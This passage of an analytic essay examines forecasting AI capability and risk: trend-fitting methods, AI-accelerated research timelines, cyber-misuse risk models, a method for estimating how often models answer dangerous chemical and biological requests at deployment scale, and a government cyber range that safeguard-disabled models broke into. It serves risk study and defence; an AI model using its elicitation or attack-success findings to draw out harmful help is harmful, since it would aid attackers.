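Todd describes the same effect in the revenue of leading AI companies. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total.

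Both findings of acceleration also cover only a limited range of work. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration favour tasks a computer can mark automatically, and that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. METR likewise restricts its estimate to well-specified tasks. WeirdML, the one measure on which progress did not accelerate, also consists of tasks a computer can mark, so it can't show how fast AI is improving at work that people have to judge, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

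## Forecasting when the curve may change

A forecaster who expects the pace of AI progress to change again can let part of the fitted curve change and hold the rest fixed. The simplest methods adjust a straight line and the most ambitious replace it with a model of the research that produces the progress, but all of them hold something fixed.

### Adjusting a straight line

The smallest adjustment is to move the line up or down until it passes through the latest score, keeping the slope the same. Economists call this intercept correction. The expanding fit from June 2026 gave 167.9 for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Intercept correction therefore raises the whole line by 6.1 points, which changes the forecast for November 2027 from 182.1 to 188.2.

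Suppose the true line has moved by δ points, and scores scatter around it with standard deviation σ. Without the correction, the expected squared error of the next forecast is δ² + σ². The correction removes δ but adds the latest score's scatter to the forecast, which makes the expected squared error 2σ². It therefore helps only if δ is larger than σ, which is about 1.2 points for record ECI scores. Part of November's 6.1-point gap may come from the change of score vintage, but the line should still be corrected because future scores will also be on the new scale.

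Intercept correction can't fix a wrong slope. In December 2024, a forecaster could have raised the line from June 2024 to pass through o1's score of 142.67. With the old slope of 2.3 points a year, the corrected line gives 146.1 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 16 points too low, compared with 29 without the correction.

To let the slope change as well, a forecaster can give older scores less weight. Each score gets a weight of 2^(−age/H), where H is the half-life, and least squares minimises the weighted sum of squared gaps between the scores and the curve. With a half-life of 180 days, a score from a year ago counts about a quarter as much as one from today. The half-life stays fixed, like the length of a rolling window.

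The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann proposed fitting the line over many windows and averaging the forecasts, to avoid relying on one window length. In June 2026, a forecaster could have used the last four scores, the last five, and so on up to all 13. The four newest scores appear in all ten windows and the oldest in only one, so averaging also gives older data less weight. The forecaster still has to choose the shortest window and the weight of each forecast in the average.

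The table shows how far each method's forecasts fell below two scores from the worked examples. The forecasts for Claude Fable 5 were made in December 2025, and those for Claude Fable 5.2 in June 2026.

| Method | Shortfall for Claude Fable 5 | Shortfall for Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed since August 2025 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Expanding | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Expanding, with intercept correction | 1.0 | 5.6 |
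| Discounted, half-life 180 days | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Average over windows of four or more | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Rolling, last six | 2.9 | 3.7 |

Discounting and averaging came between the expanding and rolling fits both times. They were never the best choice, but they avoided the worst result, which helps a forecaster who can't tell whether a break has happened. None of the methods came close to 174.

### A slope that drifts

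Those methods give a single forecast, but a changing pace also makes the forecast less certain. One way to measure this extra uncertainty is to let the slope follow a random walk. In each short interval ds, the slope changes by an independent random amount with variance σ² ds, where σ now measures how fast the slope drifts. If σ is 5 points a year per square-root year, the slope will typically have changed by 5 points a year after one year and by 10 points a year after four years.

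A change that arrives s years after the forecast origin acts for the remaining h − s years of a forecast horizon h. It moves the final score by h − s times its own size, so it adds (h − s)²σ² ds to the variance of the forecast. Adding up all the changes gives

variance = σ² ∫₀ʰ (h − s)² ds = σ²h³/3

With σ = 5 and h = 2, the variance is 25 × 8 / 3 = 66.7, so the standard deviation is about 8 points. The next table compares it with the ordinary standard error of the 13-score line, which includes only scatter around the line and error in fitting it.

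| Years ahead | Standard error of the fixed line | Standard deviation from drift | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 15.2 |

Drift in the trend's rate hardly matters for a six-month forecast, but it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty at two years. In Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts, random shocks changed the level of the series but not its long-run rate, so the variance they added grew in proportion to the horizon. Here the rate changes randomly, and early changes have more time to build up, so the variance from drift grows faster than in proportion to the horizon.

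The forecaster has to choose a value for σ, but the AI data provide little evidence for it. Epoch AI's slopes for non-reasoning and reasoning models differ by 8 points a year, and the midpoints of the two periods are about 16 months apart, which suggests a σ of about 7. Without GPT-4, the slopes differ by 3.2 points a year and the midpoints are about a year apart, which suggests a σ of about 3. A value of 5 is reasonable, but it is based on a single change in slope.

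A drifting slope doesn't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 was so far above the line in November 2026. It was 4.3 standard errors above, and allowing for five months of drift at σ = 5 reduces this only to about 3.8.

### A chance of a sudden break

A random walk spreads change evenly over time, but the arrival of reasoning models looked more like a jump. A mixture of regimes allows for jumps by giving the pace a chance of switching each year. Suppose progress now runs at 14 points a year, with a 30% chance of a break at the start of each year. A break is equally likely to halve or double the pace, and at most one occurs in two years.

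| Break | New pace (points a year) | Probability | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 49% | 28 |
| Start of year 1 | 7 | 15% | 14 |
| Start of year 1 | 28 | 15% | 56 |
| Start of year 2 | 7 | 10.5% | 21 |
| Start of year 2 | 28 | 10.5% | 42 |

The median gain is 28 points, the same as on the fixed line. But there is a one-in-four chance of gaining at least 42 points, which would be almost impossible in a forecast based on the fixed line alone. That higher chance of a large gain matters to someone who has to prepare safeguards before AI reaches a certain level.

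The mixture also gives a rule for reacting to new scores. After one year, the halved, old and doubled paces predict gains of 7, 14 and 28 points. Suppose the actual gain is 22, and gains scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 3. The doubled pace fits this gain better than the old one does, but it was less likely to begin with, so Bayes' rule makes the two almost equally likely. The forecaster should then predict about 21 points for the next year, before allowing for a further break. A gain of 16 would have left the forecast almost unchanged. The forecaster therefore reacts little to small surprises and strongly to large ones. However, the chance of a break and the list of possible paces remain fixed, so the forecaster can never assign any probability to a pace that is not on the list.

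### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Structural models try to predict the change in pace from its causes. A simple example is the calculation by which Cotra got from METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic to a roughly tenfold speed-up of research labour. As an equation, the reasoning is

g = Lᵃ · K¹⁻ᵃ / A^φ

Here g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and A is the efficiency reached so far. The exponent a determines how much labour matters relative to compute, and φ determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

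Cotra sets a at one half, which gives the 4-fold to 9-fold rise in labour described earlier. That rise is only enough to start the faster pace. Once A grows faster, so does the denominator, and g falls back unless the inputs also grow faster. Compute and hiring continue at roughly their old rates, so AI has to contribute more labour every month to keep the pace steady, which is why Cotra's final figure is higher. A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. That is more useful than a team ten times as large, because large teams lose time to coordination.

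The result depends heavily on a, which Cotra holds fixed along with the growth of compute. For g to rise 2.5-fold, labour must rise about 21-fold if a is 0.3, 6-fold if a is 0.5 and 3.7-fold if a is 0.7, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff lies within that range, so it doesn't determine a.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines whether it would compound, that is, whether AI that improves AI research would keep accelerating progress even with fixed compute. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: a higher ECI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI again.

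A simplified version of the model shows why this is hard to settle. Let r be the product of the strengths of the three stages, so that each gain in capability leads to a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.8, the gains shrink, and the first five add up to 3.4 times the first one. If r is 1.2, the gains grow, and the total is 7.4 times the first. A strength of 0.93 at every stage gives an r of about 0.8, and a strength of 1.06 gives about 1.2. Modest errors in the estimated strength of each stage can therefore change the prediction from a gradual fading to an explosion.

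METR's report most changed Davidson's view of how AI's contribution to research labour grows with the ECI. The ECI rose by about two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and over the same period AI's contribution grew far more than Davidson had expected from such a rise.

The evidence on the next link, from labour to total effort, is weaker. Progress doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps when compute is scarce. But a shortage of compute might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Progress could also slow if training runs stopped growing, because some algorithms work only at larger scales. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

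Davidson revises the link from effort back to ECI slightly upward, because some of the recent speed-up probably came from progress becoming easier. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should revise it upward by more. If labour didn't increase much, the same effort must have produced more progress than expected, unless other inputs such as hiring or experiment compute grew faster. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way".

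Some direct evidence about the quality of AI's research labour comes from Newsroom America, which reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If progress comes to depend on such judgement, a rise in ECI may bring less useful labour than the past year suggests.

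### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has turned a feedback loop of this kind into a full simulation. Its members became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

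The model uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute this requires, the group first extrapolated METR's time horizon. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and to 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, and moved the median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

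The time horizon was a poor guide in one respect, since nobody knew what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait is then

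months = d · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is today's uplift, U* the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

| Assumption changed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| d = 3.5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| U = 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
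| U = 1.04, near Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The answer depends more on how much AI helps today than on how fast the help is growing. The 1.04 comes from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey figure is probably biased upwards. Uplift, time horizons and revenue gave Kokotajlo similar dates in the full model, but the three authors' overall medians still differed widely, from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

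METR's report then surprised all of them. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

The forecasters kept the model's equations and parameter ranges fixed, and discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to all its human researchers, was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of those futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters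 now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

Filtering is a sound way to update a model that is roughly right. But when at most one simulated future in 25 survives, the forecast depends on parameter combinations that Lifland and colleagues had considered unlikely, and the equations themselves may be wrong. They looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion. In the median surviving future, AI in September 2026 already matched a typical researcher at "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful fits poorly with this, although METR tested public models, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. The new forecast also relies on METR's estimate, which has wide uncertainty and covers one company.

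### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been revising these estimates long enough that some can now be scored. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the time horizon in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt thought that o3 might have given a one-time boost, with growth since then closer to the old rate, and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. This is close to what averaging the three periods' figures would give, 177 days.

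Growth turned out to be faster than forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 214 minutes on the revised suite. A doubling time of 170 days would put Opus 4.6 at about 7.5 hours, but METR measured about 12. The measurement's wide interval includes 7.5 hours, so this result alone doesn't refute the forecast. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026 is stronger evidence against it. Greenblatt expected a time horizon of two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028. Growing from Opus 4.6's level at the measured rate, the time horizon would reach 80 hours in December 2026, about a year earlier.

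Greenblatt also lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. A reader asked whether this was an overreaction to one model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later raised the estimate to just under 30%.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little because recent growth might be faster. The table extends Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 289 minutes to 31 December 2026 at several growth rates.

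| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 212 days (long-run trend) | 18 hours |
| 174 days (implied by Cotra's median) | 24 hours |
| 109 days (models since 2024, original suite) | 62 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024, revised suite) | 110 hours |

Cotra's median moved only slightly from the old rate toward the newer ones. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Extending Opus 4.6's 12 hours at Kinniment and colleagues' rate gives about 96 hours by the end of the year, which is close to the new guess and far above the original 80th percentile. This calculation starts from a noisy estimate and combines two task suites, so the true figure could be far from 96, but it would have to be less than half that to fall within Cotra's original range.

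Cotra also made ten qualitative forecasts for 2026, which are harder to score. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer this forecast seemed to have failed, but Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. This has not happened so far, though the forecast still has a year to run. Its argument about the limits of reinforcement learning may still have been correct, because help from AI could have made up for the growth lost to those limits. A forecast can therefore identify a real cause of a slowdown and still be wrong if it assumes that every other cause stays the same.

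The errors have gone in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to 75%. In early 2025, Greenblatt had considered it plausible that time horizons would reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5's measured horizon was little more than two hours on the task suite used at the time. Forecasters who had overestimated progress in 2025 then lowered their estimates shortly before growth sped up, much as the rolling fit did in December 2025.

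How accurate these forecasts look also depends on the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from models' ECI scores with the length of tasks that AI completes in OpenAI's and Google's internal work. At 80% success, the inferred time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so these comparisons don't show that METR's trend is wrong. But a forecast of 24 hours that was too low for METR's tasks could have been too high for everyday research.

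### Language models as forecasters

Forecasters increasingly ask language models to extrapolate. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models did worse on series that grow ever faster and then may change course. They compared up to 30 models with ECI scores from 114 to 155, asking each for five percentiles of a future value.

In the cleanest experiment, the models received the first 60 steps of 50 simulated epidemics and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The epidemics grew exponentially until a public health measure brought cases down. Models with higher ECI scores tended to forecast worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy (−1 would mean that accuracy always fell as capability rose). When the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models tended to forecast better, with a correlation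 of +0.61. This suggests that the more capable models did worse on the epidemics because accelerating growth was combined with a break in the trend.

More capable models recognised the exponential growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it, but hardly changed their 10th percentiles. Models often had information about the risk, and when asked directly about past hyperinflations, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

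Merrill and colleagues chose three of the real data sets, on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, because a break had occurred in each. These series show the effect, but they can't show how often it arises. Measles data from 1928 to 1962 are better evidence because they include every usable season. Over 1,339 outbreaks by state and season, the correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. The correlation did not reverse for influenza, which rises less steeply.

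The usual tests of AI forecasting miss the problem because they use yes-or-no questions. Suppose two models give the same probability that an epidemic will pass 50 cases a week, but one puts its 90th percentile at 1,000 and the other at 10,000. If 100 cases occur, both get the same yes-or-no score. The standard penalty for setting a 90th percentile too high is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 90 for the first model and 990 for the second. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse on the full range of outcomes at the longest horizon (−0.42). Telling models that a trend "may or may not continue" improved forecasts of house prices but not of COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

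A time horizon measured in hours follows the same kind of curve as the epidemics, while the ECI is closer to the straight-line series that more capable models forecast better. The best models of late 2026 score about 20 points above any in the study, so the effect of capability may have changed. AI progress has also accelerated since 2024. A language model that extrapolated aggressively in January 2026 could have beaten Cotra's median, but the same approach would do badly if growth slowed.

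## Risk forecasts and the curve from capability to harm

A forecast of risk needs a second fitted curve, because a high score does no damage by itself. This second curve, the response curve, relates a measured level of capability to an outcome such as the yearly cost of cyberattacks. Joined to a capability forecast, it gives

H(t) = R(C(t), t)

where H is the expected harm at date t, C is capability and R is the response curve. The harm then changes at the rate

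dH/dt = (∂R/∂C) · dC/dt + ∂R/∂t

The first term is movement along the response curve as AI models improve. The second covers all changes in harm at a given level of capability, such as those that occur when criminals learn to use existing models better or companies fix weaknesses in their networks. A forecaster who holds the response curve fixed assumes the second term is zero, and a good record in forecasting capability is no evidence for that assumption.

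### A right score and a wrong risk

The line from August 2025 gave 162.05 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 ten months later. Suppose a forecaster had used that line to predict how often a certain kind of cyberattack would succeed with the model's help, using an invented response curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2(C − M)))

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed, and M is the ECI score at which half succeed. The forecaster put M at 165 and assumed that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and that each success costs $100,000.

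| Case | ECI | M | Success rate | Harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 162.05 | 165 | 36% | $36 million |
| Actual score, same response curve | 162.48 | 165 | 38% | $38 million |
| Attackers learn to use AI better | 162.48 | 160 | 62% | $62 million |
| Defenders fix common weaknesses | 162.48 | 172 | 13% | $13 million |

The error in the capability forecast adds only $2 million. If attackers improve, the harm is 1.7 times the forecast, and if defenders improve, it is about a third. Lowering M by five points has the same effect as raising capability by five points, which takes about four months at 14 points a year, but the change in M would not appear in the ECI.

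Defenders may also react to the forecast itself, which would make this a case of the Lucas critique.

### How cyber risk models draw the curve

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, ask experts to estimate the response curve instead of fitting it to recorded attacks. Their pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), related performance on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to the chance that an attacker succeeds in creating malware. The researchers concluded that the language models of early 2025 helped attackers slightly, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would help meaningfully.

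Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack. For each kind, the expected damage in a year is

H = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a success. P depends on the attacker completing a series of steps, which the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first used threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model with given scores on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench.

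For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave these estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other kinds, the researchers prompted language models to act as experts, and one human expert looked for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to give a distribution of yearly damage.

Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can have a large combined effect. If AI raises all four by 30%, the damage rises 2.9-fold. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explained most of the increase across the nine models. Errors multiply too, so if each factor could be off twofold, the product could be off about fourfold when the errors are independent and 16-fold when they all go in the same direction.

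The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the curve is least certain for highly capable models, where forecasters need it most. The language models estimated lower total risk than the experts did, and the gap widened for harder tasks. A curve based on the language models' estimates is therefore flatter than one based on the experts' estimates, and nobody yet knows which is more accurate.

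In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI, and a system that solved every benchmark task raised it further. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they publish so that experts can pinpoint their disagreements. They also think their approach improves on the usual practice of AI companies, which apply a set of safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Companies that follow that practice don't measure risk, so they can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

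The researchers call their mappings from capability to risk "static, forward-looking". When a new AI model arrives, a forecaster enters its benchmark scores and gets a risk estimate without consulting the experts again. This fixed fit is convenient, but the experts' answers also depend on the defences and criminal methods they knew in 2025, and the mapping has no term for the date. Once models solve every task, the mapping also gives every stronger model the same estimated risk. Asking the experts again each year about the same scores would show whether the response curve had moved.

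### Rare failures at deployment scale

A developer could instead measure how often its own model produces something dangerous. But evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to the most dangerous queries in a small test and extends it to a much larger number of queries.

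Their method starts from the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request almost every time and still comply once in a million tries. The researchers convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If a fraction 1/n of all queries have a score of at least ψ, they assume that for large n

log(1/n) = aψ + b

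This straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the test gives estimates of a and b. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the table's invented example, that factor is two-thirds.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that the top 1 in n reach | Status |
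|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of these 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 queries, the worst one should produce a failure about once in 60 tries.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, but 72% of them were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed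 by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues extend the curve to more queries, not forward in time. They assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the model does not change. A beta test can supply more realistic queries, but users may later change what they ask. The main experiments also leave out attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

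The method makes no prediction about the next model, which will have its own a and b. Suppose the next model in the example has the same probability for the top 1 in 100 queries, but 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 10,000 for the top 1 in 1,000. The forecast for 100,000 queries then rises from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 16. A new test needs only about a thousand queries, so developers have little reason to keep the old curve.

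### One trial and a moving response curve

Experiments with people can measure a point on a response curve directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of the 77 who had help from mid-2025 AI models, four (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of the 76 who had only the internet.

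The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

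One point isn't enough to determine how steep the response curve is. The best models of mid-2025 scored about 150 on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Over that range, novices' completion rate would have risen from 5.2% to 28% if it rose with the ECI as gently as WeirdML scores do, or to 88% if it rose as steeply as ARC-AGI scores do. The actual rate could also be below 28%, because AI advice may do little for manual skill. The trial's result is consistent with all these possibilities, so it can't support a forecast for 2027.

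Repeating the trial with newer models would give a second point, but novices may also have become better at using AI by then. Giving some participants the old models would separate the two effects, because any improvement with those models would mean that the response curve had moved.

### A steep response on a cyber range

When a task requires many steps to succeed in a row, results at or near zero are a poor guide to later results, because success can rise very quickly. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had never broken into Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

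GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on the ECI, and GPT-6 Astra's first published score was 166. If their true success rates on the range were 10% and 90%, the log-odds of success rose by 4.4 over about five points. That is 0.9 per point, compared with 0.2 for ARC-AGI, one of the steeper benchmarks. A forecaster in August would have had only failures to fit and could not have estimated from them how far away success was, even with an accurate forecast of Astra's ECI score.

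The result doesn't give the success rate against a real company. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, low enough to affect the number of attackers and attempts as well as the chance of success. A risk model that updated only P would leave out the effect on attackers and attempts.

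### Test scores and laboratories' own work

Success on tests may also overstate success in real work. Naam's November 2026 comparison uses time horizons at 80% success. The record ECI score of 1 September converts to a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal time horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Matching the models on each side gives the smaller ratios of 33 and 41 mentioned earlier. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times the companies' figures. If Naam is right, a risk forecast will be much too high if it assumes that AI can complete real tasks as long as its test time horizon.

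In an addendum, Naam answers three objections, including that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Converting the ECI to hours does extrapolate beyond the evidence. If the usual fivefold gap between 50% and 80% time horizons holds, 26.7 hours at 80% corresponds to more than 130 hours at 50%, while the tasks in METR's earlier suite went up to only about 30 hours.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Claude Fable 5 held the ECI record on 1 September, so the ratios of 133 and 177 compare Anthropic's model with other companies' work. Matching the models avoids this problem. But Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check whether its own figure would be higher.

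The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, could explain a large part of the gap. For example, a task may depend on information the AI was never given. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an AI must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With METR's average slope of 0.6, this makes the 80% time horizon five times shorter. If 19% of tasks are impossible, it becomes 32 times shorter, which is close to the whole gap for OpenAI. If more than 20% are impossible, no AI can succeed on 80% of all tasks, so there is no 80% time horizon. Measuring at 50% success would largely avoid the problem.

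But a constant share of impossible tasks lowers every time horizon by the same factor, so it can't explain why OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. Staff may have given the newer models harder work, which would hold the success rate down. Five months of data from one company can't settle this. If the slower growth continues, it will be better evidence against the extrapolations than the size of the gap is.

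The gap may also be smaller for cyberattacks than for research, because an attacker can tell at once whether an attempt to break into a network has worked. In this respect, cyberattacks resemble benchmark tasks, which a computer can score.

### Twice as fast as what?

AI companies' safety policies usually use a threshold instead of a response curve. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depends on a fitted curve, because it compares the pace of AI progress with a past pace. The concern is that AI that speeds up its own development could bring other dangers very quickly.

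Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic might "observe or expect" progress at twice both of these rates:

- the rate it would expect without significant help from AI
- the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models

Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

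Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the February version could have been read as doubling researchers' productivity, and an April revision ruled this out.

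The date the threshold is met depends largely on the baseline. The table applies the doubling rule to trends in public ECI scores from earlier sections.

| Baseline | Points a year | Pace needed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, all companies | 6 | 12 |
| All record models before April 2024 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Anthropic's record models, February 2024 to September 2025 | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| Reasoning models, all companies | 14 | 28 |

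Anthropic's best public score has risen by 22 to 25 points a year since November 2025. That is more than double the first two baselines but less than double the other two. The February version of the policy used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, which is closer to the slow end of the table. The policy needs a condition about the cause of faster progress because, with the slowest baseline, the industry would have passed the test as soon as reasoning models arrived in 2024, and hardly anyone thinks AI research assistants caused that change.

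The baseline also has to stay fixed. If progress speeds up by 40% every year, its pace will be double a fixed starting rate in just over two years, but never double the previous year's pace. An expanding or rolling baseline would rise as progress sped up, making the acceleration harder for the rule to detect.

Even a fixed baseline can mislead if it comes from an unusual period. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

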